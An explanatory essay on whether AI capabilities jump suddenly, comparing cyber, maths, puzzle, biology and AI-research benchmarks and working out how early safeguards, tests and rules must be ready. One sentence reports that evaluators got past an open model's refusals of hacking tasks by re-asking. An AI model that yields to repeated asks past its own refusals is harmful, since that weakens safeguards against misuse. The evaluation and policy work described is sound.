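Defenders can use AI to delay or prevent a rise in successful attacks. But each patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and everyone who hasn't installed it remains exposed. In 2025, NCSC's *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'* warned that attackers already needed only days to start exploiting a newly disclosed flaw, and that AI would almost certainly shorten this. Anthropic later turned a known flaw in the Linux operating system into a working attack in under a day, for less than $2,000. A record number of patches can therefore leave organisations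 that are slow to install them worse off for a while.

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks attackers will be able to automate more of their work than defenders. An attack has a clear sign of success, such as an exploit running, but a defence often doesn't. Mistakes also do more harm to defenders. A failed attack may not harm the attacker at all, but a bad patch can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve the change. Chismon says organisations can't yet rely on AI agents to defend them. If he is right, the delay gives defenders time to prepare but doesn't guarantee that they will stay ahead.

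### What would show a jump in harm

The most useful measure would be the number of successful intrusions each month, using the same definition and the same group of organisations each time. Analysts could publish a forecast range in advance, as they can for test scores, and see whether the number rises above it. Attempted attacks are a poor substitute, because AI also makes it easier to launch attacks that fail.

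New reporting rules can also create a false jump. If 40% of victims report an attack one year and 60% the next, a steady 250 attacks a month will appear as 100 and then 150. This could soon complicate European figures, because the EU's Cyber Resilience Act introduced new duties to report vulnerabilities on 11 September 2026, according to TNW.

Other data would help to show whether AI was the cause:

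- how many days pass between the disclosure of a flaw and the first attack that uses it
- how many attacks use flaws that nobody had disclosed
- how many organisations a single group attacks at the same time
- how much victims lose in ransom, repairs and lost business
- how often investigators recover records showing which model attackers used and which steps it carried out.

Comparing kinds of attack would also help. If AI is responsible, attacks that depend on finding or exploiting software flaws should increase more than those that depend on bribed employees or stolen laptops. A similar increase in every kind would suggest a cause that affects crime in general, or better reporting. A sharp rise in software attacks soon after the release of a capable open model would be stronger evidence, especially if investigators found traces of that model on the victims' systems.

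## Have other specialised fields moved in the same way?

AI models improved unusually fast at hacking in 2026, and they gained at least as much on very hard mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles. There is little sign of a similar leap in biology, though the evidence is limited. Models became much better at particular AI research tasks, but Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the overall pace of progress.

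### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI. Its hardest group, Tier 4, had 50 problems when Epoch AI released it in July 2025, and the most difficult of them take a specialist several days. A model submits a short program that returns its answer and gets a point only if the answer is right.

That month the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 6.3%, as Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 31% by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In May a Google system called the AI co-mathematician reached 48%, according to AgentWiki's *FrontierMath*. Claude Fable 5 then scored 88% in June, and GPT-6 Astra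 scored 97.6% in September.

These scores rose 40 points between May and June, but the test changed in between. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the institute corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven more on 12 June. GPT-5.5's score gives an idea of how much this affected results. The model came out in April, before Google's 48% record, yet it scored about 75% on the corrected test, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

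If no model could earn a point on those 19 faulty problems, a perfect model would have scored only 62% on the old set. Multiplying a model's old score by 50/31 therefore gives the highest score it could have had on the 31 sound problems.

| Date | Model or system | Reported score | Highest equivalent on sound problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3% | 10% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 50% |
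| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 61% |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | 48% | 77% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% (corrected set) | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% (corrected set) | 97.6% |

With this adjustment, the June jump disappears and the frontier rises quickly but fairly steadily. The adjustment probably favours the older models too much, because some errors may have been minor enough for a model to earn the point anyway. The true figures are likely to be between the two columns, so there may still have been a smaller jump in early summer.

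The test conditions also varied. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a tenfold increase in the token budget in November 2025, after models had been running out of tokens more often. Google's 48% came from a system that coordinates several agents, while its Gemini 3.1 Pro model scored 19% on its own. Chance also affects scores when there are so few problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro that each solved six problems, but not the same six.

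The available evidence doesn't suggest that OpenAI's models had an unfair advantage on FrontierMath, although OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to 28 of the original 48 private problems in Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the other 20, a difference that Epoch AI found was not statistically significant.

Few forecasters expected such high scores. In early May 2026, traders in the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more by the end of the year. But the test they were forecasting had errors that may have made 90% impossible until they were corrected, so the traders' surprise is weak evidence of a jump in skill.

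Tier 4 can no longer measure how fast frontier models are improving. Two of its 43 remaining problems are public and excluded from scoring, and GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the other 41 (97.6%).

### Problems that nobody had solved

The people who wrote the Tier 4 problems knew the answers. To test models on open questions, the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 of the 652 unsolved problems on his website, which collects problems posed by Paul Erdős. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) requires a model to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

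Five models each attempted every problem once, with up to $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). GPT-6 Astra had almost completed Tier 4, but it scored 3% on this set.

Looser attempts with bigger budgets solved three more problems, at more than $300 each. Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed. The five solutions took more than $220,000 of computing in total, compared with about $20,000 for the official test. The larger budget helped, but most of the problems remained unsolved.

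The test may also understate how much mathematics a model can do, because writing a proof in Lean can be a large project. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page written proof, but a later version in Lean needed 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the written proof could cite.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. The increase from two to 17 in two months does not by itself show a jump in capability, because the first figure is one model's score on a fixed budget, while the second counts every solution by anyone at any cost.

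That cost can be enormous. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how OpenAI used about ten thousand agents on a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. The run produced about 130 billion tokens and a proof that mathematicians were still reviewing in September. At GPT-6 Astra's list price of $50 per million output tokens, the output would cost about $6.5 million, more than 20,000 times the budget for one Erdős problem.

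AI can still cause a sudden jump in a mathematical record. For over a decade, the best result on small gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240, and OpenAI says Astra then helped reduce it to 186. But a company can try many problems and announce only the ones where its model succeeds, so a few impressive records can't show how much the model's skill improved.

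### Unfamiliar puzzles

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, then plan how to win. The score also depends on how many actions the model takes, because ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, wants to measure how efficiently a model learns.

The best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. All three scores used ARC Prize's standard set-up. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5's widest lead over its rivals was on a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, so both Anthropic and OpenAI were making large gains in this skill.

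On a different set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, the figure that OpenAI advertised. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the two set-ups differ. On the standard one, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model. These features keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations so that the model can continue from earlier work.

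The choice of set-up could change Astra's score more than any new model had. When Astra reasoned only a little before each move, it scored 17.5% on the standard set-up and 98.0% with OpenAI's software. The gap between Opus 5's 30.2% and Astra's 99.9% therefore reflects both a better model and better software. The higher score still shows what Astra can do with OpenAI's software, but it would be comparable with other companies' results only if their models also ran with their own best software.

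Even the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% can't be called a jump in the sense of a break from an earlier trend, because a new test has no earlier trend. Its designers also picked tasks that people could do and existing models couldn't, so the first scores were bound to be low. Under the S-shaped formula from earlier, with its slope set to 1, the frontier gained about one unit of capability a month from March to July and again from July to September. That is very fast, with no sign of a break between the two periods. But three scores from two companies can't establish a steady rate either, especially since a tiny error in a score near zero makes a large difference on this scale.

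ARC Prize nevertheless calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change", and some of its evidence suggests a threshold. Once a leading model worked out the rules of a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, whereas ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even after they learned to win. On OpenAI's set-up, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. If a model comes to understand each game all at once, its score can rise quickly as it learns to understand more kinds of game. However, the games have fixed rules and clear goals, so success on them doesn't guarantee the same efficiency in a messier setting.

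### Biology

The best evidence on whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology is a randomised trial of 153 people. It used models from mid-2025 and found no significant benefit on its main outcome. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared, so it is unclear whether the effect has changed since then.

The result also doesn't rule out a moderate but useful benefit from the older models. If half of the participants had AI, and it raised the share who completed a task from 20% to 30%, a trial of this size would detect the difference only about three times in ten. A small trial can still show that AI hasn't made laboratory work easy for everyone.

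Written tests are cheaper to repeat, and scores on them changed little between two recent models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.9% on the life-science test LifeSciBench and GPT-6 Astra scored 60.3%. On the genetics test GeneBench Pro, the score rose from 32.3% to 37.1%. These results show that a model can improve greatly at hacking and mathematics without improving much at biology, but they are a company's own figures for one pair of models, so they can't show the trend over a year.

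Developers also publish judgements about whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, but said that without safeguards it could significantly help attackers who already had substantial resources. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that in July Anthropic considered Claude Opus 5 less dangerous than Fable 5 in biology and chemistry, and stopped redirecting questions on those subjects to a weaker model.

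Such judgements are too coarse to measure progress, because a model that improves steadily can still cross a threshold suddenly. They also depend on the developer's caution. A company may add safeguards because it can't rule out a danger, even if no one has shown that it exists.

Laboratory work is slower to test than software. A program can run a suspected exploit thousands of times in an afternoon, but cells take days to grow, and an unsteady hand can ruin an experiment. Gusev and Bernal Neira ran into this limit when they let groups of AI agents do research with almost no guidance. Within weeks the agents produced drafts and proofs in five areas of theory. In a sixth area, which needed a laboratory, they only proposed experiments, which nobody had carried out.

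### AI research itself

AI that speeds up AI research could affect every other field. Anthropic publishes an index of the share of its research and development that Claude "leads", meaning Claude does the work under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

Steady improvement could have produced this apparent leap, because the index counts only work above a certain threshold of independence. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, so a change in how those models rate work could affect the result.

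Anthropic tests how much faster Claude can make code that trains an AI model. The test gives partial credit, so it is more informative than a pass-or-fail test. The average speedup rose from about threefold to about 52-fold over successive models, or roughly four doublings. This is clear evidence of rapid progress on a task that resembles real research.

Progress on one task need not speed up research as a whole, however. If a task takes up a share f of researchers' time and AI makes it s times faster, the whole process speeds up by

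> overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

Suppose making code faster takes up a fifth of researchers' time. A threefold improvement in that task makes research as a whole 15% faster, and a 52-fold improvement makes it 24% faster. Even if AI did the task instantly, research would be only 25% faster. AI would need to make 52-fold improvements in tasks that take up just over half of researchers' time to double the overall pace.

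This can explain why Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress despite the large gains in its test. Checking may be one of the parts that AI doesn't speed up much. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimated that they would need months to review what their agents had produced in weeks. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its work.

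OpenAI also shows less sign of a leap. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam read the company's results on real research tasks as flat. Naam's reading and Anthropic's index can both be right, because they cover different companies and different work. Together they suggest that AI is taking over more research tasks without yet speeding up research in proportion. It could still do so later, since each task AI takes over leaves less of the work running at human speed.

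### One pair of models, many fields

Fields are hard to compare when their results come from different models, dates and budgets. OpenAI's results avoid part of this problem because they cover the same two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, in each field. The last column uses the S-shaped formula again to make gains from different starting scores roughly comparable.

| Test | Field | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in units of capability |
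|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScore String Quartets | Reading sheet music | 19% | 84% | 3.1 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% | 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific computing | 22.4% | 64.6% | 1.8 |
| SRE-Bench | Reverse engineering | 55.9% | 88.0% | 1.8 |
| ExploitGym | Exploit development | 30.3% | 42.4% | 0.5 |
| GeneBench Pro | Genetics | 32.3% | 37.1% | 0.2 |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% | 0.1 |
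| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% | 0.0 |

The units are rough because tests differ in how steeply their scores rise with capability. Even so, the gain in hacking doesn't stand out. The largest gain is in reading sheet music, which poses no threat to anyone. A large gain in one skill may therefore be fairly ordinary, and cybersecurity attracts attention because of what people can do with the skill.

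A leap in one field can also make a model's abilities more even. Morris and colleagues measure unevenness by how widely a model's scores, relative to human performance, vary across skills. Between the two versions of Gemini they compared, this measure fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because the weaker skill had caught up. A jump may therefore remove a weakness, as it probably did with sheet music, or extend an existing strength.

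### Do three features explain the pattern?

In the fields with the fastest gains, programs can usually check the results, and the work happens entirely on computers. Developers have also concentrated training on mathematics and programming, though they rarely publish how much effort they devote to each field.

| Field | Can a program check success? | Is the work wholly digital? | Training effort | Record in 2026 |
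|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Often | Mostly | Unclear; AISI sees the skill mainly as a by-product | Well above trend in exploit development |
| Mathematics | Yes, for numerical answers and Lean proofs | Yes | Heavy | Very fast, perhaps without a jump |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Very fast, but no earlier trend |
| Laboratory biology | Rarely, and slowly | No | Unclear | No demonstrated jump |
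| AI research | For some tasks | Mostly, but experiments need time and chips | Heavy on coding | Fast on single tasks, not overall |

Checkable work is likely to improve quickly because it suits reinforcement learning and lets agents catch their own mistakes. If the work is also digital, each attempt takes seconds or minutes instead of days. These reasons predate the 2026 results, which makes them more convincing than an explanation invented afterwards.

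But five fields are too few to test three features, particularly when the first two nearly always occur together. Suppose we call cybersecurity, mathematics and puzzles fast, and the other two slow. A feature assigned to fields by coin toss would have a 1 in 32 chance of matching this split, and testing several features would make a chance match more likely.

Some of the pattern also comes from what researchers can measure. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on open problems, each problem in the set has a program that can check a proposed solution, so problems without such a check are left out, however good AI may be at them. Fields where success is hard to check have fewer tests, so a jump there could go unnoticed. Progress in biology may look slow partly because each trial is so expensive.

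OpenAI's results also include exceptions. Software engineering is digital work, programs can check much of it, and AI developers train their models heavily on it, yet the DeepSWE score barely moved. That test may have a ceiling, since most of the leading models scored between 67% and 74%. The LifeSciBench score also hardly changed, and the slow pace of physical experiments can't explain that, because answering its questions requires no laboratory.

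The three features therefore fit the pattern and probably explain some of it, but they aren't yet enough to predict which skill will jump next. A better test would separate the features. Legal advice, for example, is digital but hard for a program to check, while making a protein in a robot laboratory is physical work that can be checked automatically by measuring how much was made. If checking matters most, AI should improve faster at the laboratory task, after allowing for the slower experiments. A researcher would have to publish that prediction before the next models came out, and developers would have to disclose how much they had trained the models on each task.

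## How early must safeguards and rules be ready?

If nobody can predict which skill will jump next, the people who build safeguards need to decide how much time to allow for surprises. Training staff, replacing equipment and passing laws can take months or years, so this work may have to start while the best models are still far below a worrying level of skill.

### Working back from a danger level

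Suppose a safeguard must be working by the time models reach some danger level, a time horizon of H*. The safeguard's *lead time*, L, runs from the decision to build it until it works. If the horizon doubles every d months, it will double L ÷ d times in that period, so work must begin when the horizon reaches

> starting horizon = H* × 2^(−L/d)

A jump uses up some of the lead time. If a new model is J months ahead of the trend, the danger level may arrive J months early, so a cautious planner adds J to the lead time:

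> starting horizon = H* × 2^(−(L + J)/d)

As an example, take a danger level of 16 hours, a lead time of 12 months, and AISI's February 2026 doubling time of 4.7 months.

1. Without a jump, the horizon doubles 12 ÷ 4.7 = 2.55 times during the work, a 5.9-fold increase. Work must begin at 16 ÷ 5.9, or about 2.7 hours.
2. With an allowance of seven months, Epoch AI's estimate of Mythos Preview's lead on cyber tests, the figure is 19 ÷ 4.7 = 4.04 doublings. That is a 16.5-fold increase, so work must begin at about 58 minutes.

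These numbers only illustrate the method, because no single horizon marks the point at which AI becomes dangerous. A model with a two-hour horizon could badly damage a company that left its passwords exposed, while one with a 40-hour horizon might fail if the network's defenders noticed it. AISI's horizons are also based on an 80% success rate, but a criminal with thousands of targets may be satisfied with 5%.

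Slow measures have to start very early even if progress is steady. In the same example, a measure that takes one month doesn't have to start until the horizon is almost 14 hours, but one that takes three years must start while the horizon is still under five minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already had a horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025.

A mistaken doubling time can do almost as much harm as a jump. A planner using AISI's earlier estimate of eight months would have started a twelve-month job when the horizon reached 5.7 hours. If the horizon was really doubling every 4.7 months, the planner would have had only seven months to finish.

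Both planners in the example would have been unprepared for the events of 2026. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 was on the trend line, the horizon should have reached 58 minutes in June 2026 and 2.7 hours in January 2027. But Mythos Preview solved all of AISI's longest tasks in April 2026, before either date. If its horizon was eight hours, about 17 months ahead of trend, an allowance of seven months was much too small.

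### The cost of infrequent testing

Planners also have to notice that the horizon has reached the starting point. If they test models every T months, the horizon could pass that point just after a test, and they wouldn't notice for almost T months. In the worst case, T adds to the lead time just as J does.

| Time between tests | Starting horizon, no jump | Starting horizon, seven-month jump |
|---|---|---|
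| None (continuous testing) | 2.7 hours | 58 minutes |
| 1 month | 2.4 hours | 50 minutes |
| 6 months | 1.1 hours | 24 minutes |
| 12 months | 28 minutes | 10 minutes |

Testing monthly instead of yearly can therefore save up to 11 months, more than the allowance for a jump. Sarma and colleagues also think annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. They recommend real-time monitoring with systems that can both project a trend and detect when it breaks.

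Tests also take time to build. Zero Energy took five months. If the length of task the best model can manage doubles every 4.7 months, a test that takes five months to build and should stay useful for another year needs tasks about twelve times as long as the best model can manage when work on the test begins.

Outside testers may also see a model late. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports on a letter from AISI's leaders to the British prime minister, published on 30 November 2026. They warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. If testers first see a model on its release day, those months also shorten the lead time.

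### Waiting for thresholds

If capability grows steadily, there is a stronger case for waiting for evidence and acting at agreed thresholds, because tests improve and people learn more about the danger before they pay for protection against it. The best-known version of this approach is the *if-then commitment*. A developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

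Karnofsky calls a capability that triggers such protections a *tripwire*. In his main example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a person with no relevant expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. This person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to work with. The developer of a model with this ability could release it only if determined users reliably failed to get such advice from it. The developer would also have to store the model so securely that terrorists were highly unlikely to steal it.

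People who disagree about timing can accept the same commitment. Someone who expects the dangerous capability next year expects it to require protections soon, while someone who thinks the capability will never arrive expects to pay for little more than tests. A developer can also use the commitment to plan, for example by working out when to hire security staff.

A model's capability could jump past the tripwire between two tests. The Carnegie Endowment essay suggests a buffer, so that protections become necessary when a model gets close to the tripwire. The lead-time formula is one way to set the buffer's size. Even with a buffer, a test can miss a capability that better prompts, further training or extra tools would bring out.

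If-then commitments may suit only part of the danger from hacking. Karnofsky thinks they work best for preventing a few distinct catastrophes, and that reacting may be better when harm builds up through many smaller incidents. The commitments may therefore suit an attack that shuts down a national power grid better than ransomware, which does its damage through thousands of separate crimes. One tripwire also can't cover all the dangers, and *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed six.

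Developers may also ignore a threshold once a model reaches it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an online essay, lists tripwires that people might have written in 2020, such as AI that appears to deceive its users. It argues that models have now crossed all of them or come close, so companies should pause development. But those tripwires may have been poor ones, since a model can behave deceptively in a test without being able to cause a catastrophe. Either way, relying on thresholds that people wrote years in advance is risky. Karnofsky himself doesn't expect voluntary commitments to be enough in the long run, and thinks governments will have to regulate developers more strictly than they would regulate themselves.

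### Preparing for jumps

If jumps are likely, the case for safety margins is stronger, because a model may go from well below a threshold to well above it in a single release. So is the case for *standing powers*, which are legal powers that an agency already holds when an emergency begins. For example, a law could let a regulator delay a release for 60 days if a model passed a specified test, so that parliament wouldn't have to debate the power after the model existed.

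*Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that the UK clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before criminals use them routinely. Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download.

Powers that officials improvise in a crisis may work badly. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that government review with unknown standards and contested legal authority is unlikely to make AI reliably safer. A company might pass the review because it had good relations with the government. The article also warns that reviewing models only before public release misses risks from models that companies use internally.

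Agencies can also draft emergency rules, train staff and rehearse recovery from an attack in advance, without committing anyone to a particular response. Sarma and colleagues compare this to defence planning, where officials prepare for a serious attack without first agreeing how likely it is. They suggest concrete triggers for revising a plan, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research.

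The same advice can suit both sudden jumps and steady growth. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI*, favours releasing early versions of risk-management practices and improving them through use. If capability jumps, a rough safeguard that already works may be more useful than a better one due next year, while steady growth leaves time to improve the rough one.

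### Two ways to be wrong

Rules written too early may target the wrong danger. Karnofsky mentioned hacking in 2024, but chose chemical and biological weapons for his detailed example. Two years later, AI improved sharply at developing exploits, with little sign of a similar leap in biology. But some protections, such as strong security against model theft, help against both dangers.

Strict rules can also take great effort to enforce. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. That effort was easier because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, a physical material that governments can try to control. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes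 that limits on the spread of AI would also block helpful uses along with harmful ones.

Delay in making rules does the most harm when something irreversible happens first. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can add safeguards, ban users or withdraw it. Once people have copied an open-weight model, nobody can recall it, and users can remove its safeguards. A rule on open release therefore has to be in force before a model is released to have any effect on that model.

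Suppose that preparing seven months early costs an extra £10 million, and that a jump would cause £200 million of avoidable damage if no one had prepared. Preparing early is worth paying for if the chance of such a jump is above 10 ÷ 200, or 5%. If the preparations have only a 50% chance of suiting the danger that arrives, the chance of a jump must be above 10%. General measures such as tested backups are easier to justify because they help against many kinds of attack.

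### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and wide access to it an *adaptation buffer*. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

Toner doesn't think governments can keep a dangerous capability away from attackers forever. Although the best models get more expensive to train each year, matching any fixed level of capability gets cheaper. She says something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. She compares this to a world where nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land had enough in the soil. Inspectors would have to watch more and more people and would still miss some.

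Toner would use the buffer to strengthen society's defences. Governments could help power and water companies prepare for AI-driven attacks, and plan how the economy would recover from a large one. Security companies could build the newest models' skills into widely used products before attackers got them. She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide access, or forecasters can identify a coming capability sooner, so that preparation starts before any model has it.

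Toner admits that the buffer could still be too short, especially if several new dangers arrive within a few years. The buffer also does little against a model that escapes human control, because that danger comes from the most advanced model itself.

### How long the buffer lasts

The best available measure of the buffer is how far open-weight models lag behind the leading *closed* models, which people can use only through their developers. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the two. On 70 short hacking tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

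The lag on cyber tests was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar range of four to eight months for general ability, based on other organisations' data. The seven-month figure for hacking is less certain than the four-month one because AISI has only a few simulated networks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best results from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

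How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones seems to depend on which hacking skill a test measures. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* describes tests by two companies in which the open-weight GLM-5.2 did well against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at finding vulnerabilities and investigating attacks, at half the cost. Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, did better than GLM-5.2. But a joint British and American evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models on tests that included exploit development. In June, Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that open models had closed the gap, a claim that is more plausible for finding vulnerabilities than for exploiting them.

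Forecasts based on an average lag can be too early or too late. In spring 2026, *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, assumed that Chinese models were seven months behind and expected them to match Claude Opus 4.6 by September. GLM-5.2 did so in June on AISI's short tasks, but on The Last Ones it matched Opus 4.6's progress only up to step 11, then stalled.

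The NCSC expects open models to reach roughly GPT-6 Astra's level of hacking ability during 2027. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, based this on open models trailing closed ones by four to six months, Help Net Security reports. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so that lag alone gives a range of January to March 2027. Haigh's wider range is sensible because AISI measured the lag using open models that matched closed ones from before the April 2026 jump, and it may not hold for later models.

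A jump could make the buffer longer or shorter, depending on what caused it:

- If one company makes a seven-month leap and open models stay on the old trend, a lag of four to seven months grows to between 11 and 14.
- If other developers quickly learn how to make the same leap, the lag stays about the same.
- If the leap comes from new agent software that works with existing open models, attackers may get it at once.

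Toner mentions the last possibility as one way the buffer could fail. Planners who add months to their lead time to allow for a jump therefore shouldn't assume that the jump will also lengthen the buffer.

A buffer of A months lets planners start A months later, provided the harm really does depend on wide access:

> starting horizon = H* × 2^(−(L + J − A)/d)

Even so, if the buffer lasts four to seven months and there is no jump, a twelve-month programme must begin five to eight months before any model reaches the danger level. In the 16-hour example, that means starting when the horizon is between 4.9 and 7.7 hours. Only measures that take less than about four months can wait until somebody demonstrates the capability.

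Attackers may also get the capability more cheaply than defenders did. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model with a similar success rate on short tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude cost $12.50 per task at list prices and DeepSeek cost $0.28, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. DeepSeek occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times.

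### Who gets to use the buffer

Restricted access gives a head start only to the defenders who have it. IAPS warned in spring 2026 that Project Glasswing might leave out important defenders. Its known members were mostly large technology companies, and it appeared not to include Siemens, Rockwell or Schneider Electric, which make equipment that controls power grids, water plants and factories. Many open-source projects also couldn't easily pay to use Mythos Preview, which cost about five times as much to run as Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic later added another 150 organisations, but that may not have filled the most important gaps.

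A defender who has to wait for an open model gets the new capability on the same day as the attackers. Restricting access to a model can still help that defender indirectly, for example if Microsoft uses Mythos Preview to fix flaws in Windows. It helps a water company much less if the company runs specialised machinery that nobody with access to the model has examined.

IAPS proposes a separate access programme for industrial equipment, run with US national laboratories. It also proposes public money for open-source security, and points to a German programme that pays both the researchers who find flaws and the maintainers who repair them. Paying only for discovery would add to a backlog that maintainers already can't clear. Wider access also adds risk, because each new organisation is another place where an attacker could steal login details for the model.

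Industrial operators may also be too slow to use a head start. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 organisations in which only 15% installed patches at least once a month. In most sectors, the usual interval was three months or longer. About half named a lack of staff or expertise as a main obstacle, and about half named the cost of stopping equipment. An operator that patches every three months would patch only once or twice in a buffer of four to seven months.

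### Policies that suit both pictures

The table compares the main types of policy. Those in the last four rows are the most robust, because none of them depends on knowing in advance whether capability will grow steadily or jump suddenly.

| Policy | If growth is steady | If capability jumps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act when a model reaches a threshold | Works for quick measures | Comes too late | Tests can miss a capability |
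| Act earlier, with a safety margin | Spends money sooner than necessary | Works if the margin is large enough | May target the wrong danger |
| Standing legal powers | Can wait until evidence is strong | Are ready at once | Officials could misuse them |
| Permanent limits on who has a capability | Become harder to enforce as costs fall | Buy some time | Block defenders and other useful work |
| Frequent testing | Shows when to begin | Reveals the jump sooner | Models may outgrow the tests |
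| Forecasts of threshold dates | Are fairly accurate | Are useful only with a wide range | A single date gives false confidence |
| Staged access | Gives chosen defenders a head start | Still gives them a head start | Leaves some defenders out |
| Faster patching | Reduces existing risk | Reduces the damage from better attacks | Some equipment is hard to stop or update |

A developer that forecasts when its models will cross a threshold should publish a range of dates, and safeguards should be ready by the earliest date. Suppose a developer expects to cross a threshold in September 2027 but thinks any date from March 2027 to March 2028 is plausible. If a safeguard takes twelve months to build, work on it should start by March 2026.

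Such forecasts will sometimes be badly wrong, as AISI's was for Zero Energy. Publishing the forecast was still useful, because planners learned from the error that they needed larger margins. Old risk assessments need revising for the same reason. Help Net Security reports that Haigh told organisations to treat any analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

Staged access works only while the capability stays inside closed models, so its benefit depends on what defenders do in that time. Even when open models catch up with last spring's frontier models, defenders may already have better ones. Toner thinks this will help in some cases, but not enough to replace other preparations. A hospital that gets a stronger model still needs staff who know how to use it and permission to change its systems.

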